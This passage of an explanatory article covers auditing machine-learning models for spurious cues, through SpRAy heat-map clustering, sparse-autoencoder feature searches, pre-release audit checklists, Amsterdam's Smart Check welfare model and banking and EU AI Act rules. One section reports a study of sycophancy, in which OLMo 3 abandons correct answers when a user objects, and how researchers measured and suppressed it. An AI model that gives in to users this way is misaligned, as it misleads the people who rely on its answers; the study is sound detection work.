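where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are two heat maps, $\sigma$ sets how close they must be to count as similar, $S$ is the matrix of all the similarities and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of its row sums. Each eigenvalue of $L$ near zero indicates a separate group. Suppose three identical heat maps highlight a corner, two identical ones highlight a horse, and the similarity between the two kinds is practically zero. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups.

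Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. It was a Fisher vector model, an older design that feeds a summary of small image patterns to a linear classifier. Its heat maps for horses fell into four groups. One highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of equestrian sport. The other two highlighted a copyright tag at the bottom of the picture, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs.

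About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag. When the researchers edited it out of one, the model no longer classified the photograph as a horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model classified that as a horse. Test scores did not reveal this reliance on the tag. The model's average precision for horses, which measures how well it ranks horse photographs above the others, was 80.45%, against 81.60% for a neural network that relied on the horse and rider. The tag had gone unnoticed in a popular benchmark for almost a decade.

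The aeroplane example is better evidence for SpRAy than the horse example, because the researchers had already found the tag on the horse images by looking at individual heat maps. The neural network needed square images, so the software padded oblong ones by repeating the border pixels. Around aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 categories. SpRAy put these images in a group of their own, and changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

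A simpler check also works without a named cue, provided each photograph has a box drawn around the object. The auditor divides the average positive heat-map score per pixel outside the box by the average inside it. By this measure, the Fisher vector model relied heavily on the surroundings for boats and aeroplanes. It recognised boats by the water and classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. The ratio can't detect a cue inside the box, and a high value may be harmless if the surroundings are a reasonable clue.

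### Where the clustering failed

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy on harder cases in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They prepared nine image collections, each with a known cue that correlated with the label, and trained a small network on each. Eight of the collections had 1,000 images and at least one class in which only 10 images broke the pattern. They then checked whether SpRAy could sort the images by the cue. The accuracy figures are for the groups SpRAy produced, from worst to best.

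| Task | Cue | Usable result | Images in the right group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background | Both versions | 81.8–100% |
| Is the person smiling? | How opaque a watermark is | One of two versions | 20.0–99.4% |
| Is the person blond? | Gender | Neither version | – |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | The hospital's colour cast | One of two versions | 64.5–99.8% |
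| Is the ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle | The only version | 63.4–96.5% |

SpRAy gave no usable grouping in four of the nine cases. Among images of people who were not smiling, it put 30 in the group with an opaque watermark, but only 6 belonged there, a precision of 20%. It missed 4 of the 10 images that did belong. The high figures are less impressive than they look, because 98% of the images in that class had a faint watermark, so assigning them all to one group would have scored 98%.

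The watermark was probably harder to find than the horse tag, because it appeared in every picture and only its strength varied. The blond-hair networks also relied on their cue less than most of the other networks did, which would have made their heat maps less distinct.

Even the successes needed a lot of help from the researchers. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender mostly drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots of the heat maps. They tried many settings, and the best network layer to take the scores from differed between data sets. They also knew what the cue was, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have repeated their results. The study therefore tested SpRAy under easier conditions than a search for an unknown cue would involve.

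But some of the failures might count as discoveries in a real audit. In one collection of tissue images, SpRAy grouped together a few slides from the same class that had a black bar across them. In the blond-hair data, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted both groupings as misses because they were looking for something else, and they did not test whether the networks used the bar or the background. An auditor who wasn't looking for a particular cue would have had two new candidates to test.

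### Repairing a model once the cue is known

Delzer and Bender also compared five ways of repairing the networks. Four of them require each image to be labeled as having the cue or not. The table gives average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four combinations of class and cue. A model that follows only the cue gets about 50%. The figures are averages over the five collections for which SpRAy gave usable labels.

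| Repair | True cue labels | SpRAy's labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Retrain the last layer on equal numbers from each group (DFR) | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Give more weight to the groups with the largest errors (Group DRO) | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Remove the cue's direction from the network's activity (P-ClArC) | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| Penalise sensitivity to that direction (RR-ClArC) | 79.1% | 75.8% |
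| Add altered images that a teacher has checked (CFKD) | 85.0% | Needs no labels |

Differences of a few points mean little here because, for most of the collections, the researchers had only two validation images from each rare group for choosing the best settings. On the follicle images, P-ClArC did better with SpRAy's imperfect labels (78.3%) than with the true ones (76.6%), probably by chance.

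The winning method can also be used to find cues that nobody has named. For each training image, a generator makes a small, realistic change that reverses the network's prediction. If the generator makes the watermark on an unsmiling face bolder and the network then predicts "smiling", the teacher rejects the change, and the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. The teacher only has to recognise a smile, not name the cue. A person who looks through the rejected changes can see which cues change the network's predictions.

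But the method's lead over the others is partly due to how the experiment was set up. The experiment replaced the human teacher with a network trained on balanced data, and a team with enough balanced data to train such a network would have little need for the repair. The method also brought no improvement on one collection of tissue images, where accuracy stayed at 75.4%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the altered slides were realistic.

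### Several shortcuts in one model

SpRAy's groups mix shortcuts with legitimate strategies, and a person has to tell them apart. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method that separates the two before grouping. It compares heat maps from the model under audit, a reference model, and a model that learns to predict a suspect attribute, such as sex. The reference model learns the same task as the audited model, but from data in which that attribute is balanced across the labels.

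The method divides each image into a grid and ranks the squares by their heat-map scores, once for each model. It then measures how well the audited model's ranking agrees with the attribute model's, after removing whatever the reference model can explain:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TR}\,r_{AR}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TR}^2)(1 - r_{AR}^2)}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between two rankings, and $T$, $A$ and $R$ stand for the audited, attribute and reference models. If $r_{TA}$ is 0.6 and the other two correlations are 0.5, $\rho$ is 0.47. If $r_{TA}$ is 0.25 instead, $\rho$ is zero, because the audited and attribute models agree no more than expected from their shared resemblance to the reference model. That resemblance might arise because all three rely on the middle of the picture, for example.

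Each square's contribution to $\rho$ gives a shortcut map. Swapping the roles of the attribute and reference models gives a task map, which shows the squares that matter to the diagnosis or other intended task. The next step is to look for patterns that recur across these pairs of maps. The main experiments use eight patterns, and an image can belong partly to several.

The researchers tested it on five data sets with deliberately unbalanced training data. In one, a model trained on few blond men judged whether people were blond. Of the ten images most typical of one pattern, nine showed men and eight showed blond people, and the model was wrong about nine of the ten. The task maps highlighted the hair, while the shortcut maps highlighted the lower part of the picture. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the attribute was sex, the shortcut maps tended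 to highlight the breast shadow or other areas outside the lungs. The published examples are the two patterns out of eight whose top ten images had the highest error rates, so they show the method at its best.

It is less clear whether the highlighted areas cause the errors. If they do, covering them should narrow the gap in accuracy between groups of people or images. It did on the chest X-rays, but the gap widened on bird photographs and tissue slides. Achara and colleagues had more consistent success by weakening the shortcut areas inside the network while strengthening the task areas. A square can also appear on the shortcut map because both models ranked it unexpectedly low, so a bright area may be one that neither model uses.

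This method requires the auditor to suspect a cue, such as sex or the hospital, before training the other two models. It then shows where the cue is and which images it affects.

### Searching through internal features

A cue that has no clear place in the image may still have one inside the network. An internal feature is a pattern of activity there that corresponds to something recognisable in the input. To list such patterns, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activity $z$ as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

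$$z \approx b + \sum_k a_k d_k$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_k$ is a pattern, and $a_k$ is its strength, which is zero for nearly all patterns at any one time.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, published by the research company Goodfire in November 2026, Fel, Kowal and colleagues used this to look for a shortcut in detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. The researchers made the problem as severe as possible by training on 576 X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither. They trained only a linear classifier, which took its input from an existing X-ray network that they left unchanged.

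The search went as follows:

1. A sparse autoencoder rewrote the network's activity in terms of 12,288 internal features, with at most 64 active in any one patch of an image.
2. The researchers kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without.
3. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, described what each feature highlighted and rated from 0 to 10 how spurious it was. It had no labels showing which patients had drains.
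4. The features rated 8 or higher gave each of 600 other X-rays a score. Within each diagnosis, the researchers compared the 40% with the highest scores and the 40% with the lowest. The differences in network activity gave them the directions that represented the cue.
5. They retrained the classifier with a penalty on its sensitivity to those directions.

They ran the third step with two prompts. The first, for tubes, drains and lines, selected 24 features. The second, for any cue that was not itself evidence of a collapsed lung, selected 38. Only the second tests a search for unnamed cues, because the first already named drains. It found the drain, along with heart monitor leads, text printed on the image, and the strip of padding along the image's edge.

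Before the repair, the classifier's accuracy on its worst combination of diagnosis and drain was 33.3%. The same classifier trained on balanced data reached 56.0%. With the features from either prompt, several versions of the penalty reached at least 56.0%. This improvement also tests the search, since penalising harmless features would be unlikely to help the worst group so much.

The repaired classifier is still poor at 56%, because guessing would be right half the time. The test set had only 25 patients in each combination, so the uncertainty around that figure runs from roughly 37% to 73%, and a small lead over balanced training is not evidence that the repair works better. The language model had no drain labels, but the search was not entirely blind, because the researchers had used those labels to balance the 600 X-rays and choose the settings. The language model may also have known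 to expect the drain, which is a well-known example in published research.

Removing an internal feature can create a false sense of safety. In an experiment on bird photographs, Fel and colleagues used an existing erasure method to remove information about the background from one layer of a network while the network continued training. At that layer, the original background detector then had an AUC of 0.44 and a newly trained linear detector had 0.59, both close to guessing. A more flexible detector still had an AUC above 0.98. The information had moved into a form that linear detectors could not pick up at that layer, though they could two layers later. An auditor who rechecks a repaired model should therefore train new detectors and also test the model's behaviour.

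### Cues in language models

Phrasing can be a cue in text, much as blur can be in an image. If a sentence pattern appears mostly in medical questions in a language model's training data, the model may treat any question with that pattern as medical, even though no single word identifies the pattern. An auditor who suspects this can edit the prompt and check whether the answer changes.

The edit needs a control, because language models often respond to changes that should not matter. Suppose the auditor rewrites 200 questions to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and 30 answers (15%) change. If a second rewrite that keeps both the meaning and the pattern changes 24 answers (12%), the pattern accounts for only 3 of those 15 percentage points. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the auditor also has to ask each version several times.

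Fel and colleagues used a test of this kind for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A model answers a multiple-choice question, the user says the answer is wrong, and the auditor counts how often the model changes its answer. The objection contains no information about the question, so a model that gives in is relying on a spurious cue. Earlier work had found that OLMo 3, an open language model, became much more sycophantic in a late stage of training, when it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

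Searching OLMo 3's training data did not reveal the cause of its sycophancy. Another language model classified fewer than 1% of the answers as sycophantic, and more of those were among the rejected answers than the preferred ones. Removing 30,000 of about 125,000 answer pairs reduced the sycophancy only slightly. The suspected cause is a difference in style between the two models that wrote the answers. The model that wrote the preferred answers is over ten times as sycophantic as the other, and OLMo 3 may have learned sycophancy from its style, even in pairs where neither answer expresses agreement.

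Using the model's internal activity worked better. The researchers took the average activity when the model gave in and subtracted the average when it held firm to get a direction for sycophancy. By adding or subtracting this direction, they could move the share of changed answers anywhere between 0% and 90%. A random direction lowered it only to 43%. Penalising reliance on the sycophancy direction during training kept sycophancy near its earlier level, with little loss of what the model was meant to learn. This worked for models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters.

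The researchers found the direction by starting from examples of the behaviour, so they were testing a cue they had already named. A blind search could easily have missed it. When they had a language model describe the text that most strongly activated the direction, most descriptions were about formatting and sentence boundaries. Descriptions of agreement appeared only for the first eight layers. An auditor who relied on such descriptions to pick out suspicious features, as in the chest X-ray search, might have discarded the direction that controlled the behaviour.

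### What every search needs

SpRAy can find a cue only if the data contain enough examples of it. The copyright tag was on a fifth of the horse photographs. If a cue appears in one image in 1,000, a set of 5,000 will contain about five, which are unlikely to form a visible group. A cue that the model uses in every image is just as hard to find, because the heat maps all look alike and form a single group.

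A person or a model then has to identify what the examples have in common, which is easy when it is a copyright tag but hard when it is a colour cast. On tissue slides, Achara and colleagues found that both the shortcut maps and the task maps were mostly diffuse, so there was little a person could point to.

The last requirement is an intervention showing that the output depends on the cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse Clever Hans could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Without such a test, a search can end with a convincing candidate that doesn't affect the output.

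*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, October 2026) may be an example of searching for cues that nobody has named. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention heads determine which patches each layer draws information from. In one such network, a single head out of 144 focused on the corner of the image, where hospitals print text, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When the researchers painted over the corner, the head's attention to the lungs increased in those X-rays but not in the others.

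They then switched off the corresponding head in a classifier trained to diagnose chest X-rays. Its diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images in which the head had concentrated on the corner and for 5.2% of the rest. Switching off two more heads raised the figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network must also store the information about the text elsewhere, so that removing a few heads makes no difference.

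It is at least as likely that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the text. The head already behaved this way in a network trained only on everyday photographs, which suggests that it responds to sharp contrast in general and did not learn a shortcut from X-rays. Comparing the classifier's diagnoses before and after painting over the text would help decide between the two explanations.

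## Carrying out an audit before release and deciding what counts as a pass

Once people have seen a list of important variables, they can usually think of a good reason for each one. So before any testing, the auditor and the team should agree on which variables the model may use and which findings would stop its release. The tests can then run in roughly this order, starting with those that take the least effort.

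| Step | Record to keep | Finding that should stop release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the model's purpose and its expected and forbidden variables | A dated list with a reason, an expected direction and a time of recording for each variable | The model receives a forbidden variable, or one recorded too late |
| 2. Group correlated variables | The groups, and how well they predict each protected attribute | Nobody can say what a variable measures |
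| 3. Measure reliance on each group | The rise in error and the change in predictions after shuffling | The model relies on a group that should not matter |
| 4. Repeat the explanation | Method, baseline, number of runs and how often the top variables changed | The reasons the team plans to give people change from run to run |
| 5. Retrain with new seeds | The range of reliance, and each model's stress-test results | The model chosen for release fails a stress test |
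| 6. Test at other sites and in other years | Separate results for each site, year and group of people | Results fall below the agreed limit anywhere that resembles the place of use |
| 7. Change every suspect cue | The edit, a control edit and the decisions that changed | A cue that should not matter changes more decisions than the limit allows |
| 8. Decide | A signed decision, the tests left undone and the events that require a new audit | An earlier finding is unresolved, or a necessary test was inconclusive |

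Writing down the expected direction in step 1 takes almost no effort. If a doctor on the pneumonia project had written "asthma raises the risk", even an engineer would have noticed that the model had learned the opposite. Step 7 comes late because the earlier steps identify most of the suspect variables. Step 5 shows how much the model might change later, but the team can't use an average over retrained models to pass the one it will release.

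An inconclusive test should not count as a pass. Suppose a lender allows a cue to change at most 0.5% of decisions. If the auditor edits the cue in 100 applications and no decision changes, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The auditor would need about 600 applications without a change to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%. If the team repairs the model after a failure, the repaired model needs to go through steps 3 to 7 again, preferably on new data.

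### Why a good score should not offset a bad one

Combining the results into one grade can hide a serious failure. Suppose an explanation scores 1.0 for repeatability, 0.9 for agreement with another method and −0.07 for how well it matches the model's behaviour. Its average is 0.61, slightly higher than that of an explanation with 0.6 on all three, even though the first explanation has almost no relation to how the model behaves.

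The −0.07 is a real figure from El-Mahmoud and colleagues' audit of network-intrusion detectors. They compared standard attribution methods with versions designed to avoid impossible network traffic, such as a non-TCP connection with TCP settings switched on. To measure how well the attribution scores matched the model, they replaced the highest-scoring variables with their averages and correlated the scores with the resulting drop in the model's output. On their neural networks, the correlation for LIME averaged 0.28 in the standard version and −0.07 in the restricted one. For SHAP, it was 0.63 and 0.62.

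Standard LIME chose the same top variables in every run for six of 12 combinations of model and data set. In those six cases, the overlap between runs of the restricted version averaged only 0.575. El-Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the perfect scores depended on how LIME generated its altered copies. But their version changed the random sampling as well as repairing impossible cases, so the new sampling may have introduced some of the variation. SHAP and integrated gradients also scored a perfect 1.0 for repeatability, but only because their calculations involved no randomness.

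High agreement between methods can be just as uninformative. Two of the restricted methods had a correlation of 0.971 on one data set, but they explained the same network and chose their baselines by the same rule. Usefulness for another purpose also doesn't make up for a poor match with the model. The researchers used a ranking from restricted integrated gradients to drop 90.5% of the inputs, and the F1 score fell by 0.89 points, but the method matched the model less well than the standard version did (0.43 against 0.57).

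El-Mahmoud and colleagues call their six-part profile "noncompensatory", meaning that each property relevant to the intended use needs adequate evidence of its own. They set no pass marks. Their measure of how well an explanation matches the model also has a weakness, because it replaces variables with averages and can create traffic data that could not occur in reality.

Requiring a pass on every test can block a sound model. If a sound model faces 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The auditor can repeat each failed test on new data and stop the release only if the model fails again, which cuts the chance of wrongly stopping a sound model to about 5%. This is better than averaging the scores, which would hide real failures along with false alarms. However, a test that catches a real fault 90% of the time would catch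 it only 81% of the time if the model had to fail twice, so it may be better to stop the release at the first failure when testing for the most dangerous faults.

### Auditing an update

A pass applies to one version of the model. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, propose a quick comparison to run when version B replaces version A. For each case, they set one variable at a time to its average in the training data (or an average of the mean and the median) and record how far the model's score for a class falls. They do this for both versions and subtract:

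$$\Delta\phi(x) = \phi_B(x) - \phi_A(x)$$

Suppose an update replaces model A from the copied-variable example, which predicts $2x_1$, with model C, which predicts $2x_2$. When both variables equal 1, the prediction stays the same but the scores change by (−2, 2). Comparing the scores therefore detects an update that an accuracy test would miss.

Hemmat and Fatemi tried the comparison on 45 updates, covering five kinds of model on three small data sets. In five updates that changed little more than a technical setting, the ten most important variables stayed the same. Allowing deeper trees in a gradient boosting model for breast cancer produced the largest shift in how importance was divided among the variables, a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.357 (0 means no change).

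They suggest three verdicts:

- An update is benign if the total change in scores is small, the top-ten lists overlap by more than 0.9, and the changes in the scores add up to the change in output.
- It is "behaviour-aligned" if the total change is medium or large and has a correlation above 0.6 with the change in output across cases. The team can release it if accuracy improves, after a short human check.
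- It is risky if the total change is medium or large but that correlation is below 0.2, or if the divergence exceeds 0.15.

The second verdict is too lenient. Suppose the new version adds a direct effect of age, which the lender has forbidden. With standardised data and the average as the baseline, the scores change by exactly as much as the output in every case. The correlation is therefore 1, and under this verdict the update needs only a short check. The auditor should check the update against the list of forbidden variables first, whatever the correlation.

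The auditor also needs to adjust the limits to the type of model. Random forests had an average total change of 36.2, compared with 2.2 for support vector machines. Part of this gap is probably an artefact, because forests often predict probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which become extreme values when converted to log odds. To learn how much change is normal, an auditor can retrain version A with several new seeds and compare those models with each other.

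### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took many of these precautions with a welfare model and still had to abandon it. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in a higher share of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the methods and most of the figures.

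Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the same kind of readable additive model that Caruana and colleagues had used for pneumonia. Its 15 variables included previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, also mentions housing and income. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. An advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates had persuaded them to remove age and use fewer variables, but the council wanted the city to stop the project.

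The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had deserved investigation. The city admitted that this label was partly subjective. Before the pilot, the city ran the model on about 11 months of applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts investigated the flagged ones again without consequences for the applicants. The original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently.

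| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of these measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because needless investigations cause the harm. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones had been labelled as deserving investigation. With rates that different, no realistic model could make all four measures equal across the two groups.

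The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It then retrained the model, giving more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between parents and other applicants had grown, which the city had not tested for.

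The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 the city stopped the project, which had cost roughly €535,000.

The variable list correctly showed that the model did not use nationality or gender directly, but it did not show who would be wrongly flagged. A search for proxy variables might have found the source of the original gap, but it would not have shown whether the labels reflected past investigators' prejudice.

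The list also could not show that the threshold was badly chosen. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. More than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. In data where half the cases deserve investigation, a score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of applicants deserve it and nothing else differs, the same evidence gives odds of about 0.096 to 1, or a probability of 9%. This probably explains much of the excess flagging, which a higher threshold would have reduced.

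The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. Suppose the pilot had 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 12% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 14.6%, a difference of 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 6. The pilot's manager wanted another year of testing but accepted that the city could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate, which was a good reason not to use it. The retrained model should first have gone through a trial on new applications with no consequences for anyone, as the original had.

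The city's entry in the Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the claim, made before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it leaves out the pilot's results.

### Explaining an opaque model or requiring a readable one

Smart Check was readable, and reading it did not prevent the failure. This is relevant to a 2019 argument by Cynthia Rudin, who helped define model reliance, that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation has to be wrong somewhere, and the reader can't tell where.

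Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate on tables of meaningful variables. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, the proprietary score. The pneumonia data support her claim, since the readable model was slightly more accurate than the less readable ones built from many trees.

Defenders of opaque models reply that many tasks have no such table. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a chest X-ray model can't be a short list of rules about pixels. They also point out that a formula can mislead people even when they can inspect it. If $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$ in $10x_1 - 8x_2$, a reader who takes the terms separately will think that $x_2$ lowers the prediction. A model with hundreds of terms may also be too long to read in practice.

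A simple rule can also be unfair. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that a simple rule-based profile, which the Dutch education agency used from 2012 to 2023 to select students for checks, contributed to indirect discrimination. This does not contradict Rudin's argument, because she did not claim that readable models are always fair. With a readable model, the auditor does not need to check whether an explanation matches the model, but still needs to test the model on other sites, groups and labels.

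For tabular data, a reasonable rule is to train a readable model first and accept an opaque one only if it is better by an amount that matters for the decision. For images and free text, teams often have no readable model of similar accuracy, so they have to audit an opaque one by changing its inputs and testing it in new environments.

### What the rules require

On 17 April 2026 three American banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the new guidance, validation should generally come before a model's first use. A bank that urgently needs the model sooner should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Validation consists of a review of the model's design, a comparison of its outputs with real outcomes, and continued monitoring.

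The guidance suggests that "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical for some models than evaluating their theory. It doesn't prescribe an explainability method or a pass mark for explainability. It also warns that using a model beyond its original purpose adds risk and may call for further analysis. This would apply to a hospital that used a mortality forecast to triage patients.

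SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than \$30 billion in assets, and it is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications must work out suitable controls itself. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, which may leave out simple risk profiles like the Dutch one.

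The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment published in July 2026 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include decisions on credit and public benefits. The duties apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

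Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organisations using it to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Its instructions must state its purpose, accuracy and known risks. They must also include information relevant to explaining its output "where applicable", and its performance for specific groups "when appropriate". All of this information must be correct, which arguably covers explanations too, but the article gives no method for checking an explanation against the model.

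Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life (European Commission, *Article 15*). The Act leaves the measures and limits largely to standards, which arrived late, and this was one reason for the postponement.

Systems already on the market before the duties apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendment's explanation of this exemption does not mention retraining, which can change the variables a model relies on without changing its design. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline in August 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

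Auditors need data on attributes such as ethnicity to test for bias, but privacy law restricts its use. The amendment also adds Article 4a, which allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data will do. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards.

### Independence and access

A developer can shape explanations to mislead, so an audit needs someone independent who can choose the test cases and run the model on them. The Federal Reserve asks for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. It applies the same principles to models that banks buy, even though the seller may withhold the code and data.

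Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports unusually good access, including the code and several versions of the model, but data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records. The journalists therefore designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for eight demographic characteristics. This arrangement could work for other public bodies, but outsiders have to trust the figures they receive. The journalists saw no sign that the city had altered its figures, but they could not have ruled it out.

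The city also could not reproduce how it had split its data into training and test sets, and some of its new results differed from those it had published. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not report the data splits and random seeds needed to repeat their audit exactly. An auditor should keep the splits and seeds with the model file so that someone else can repeat the tests.
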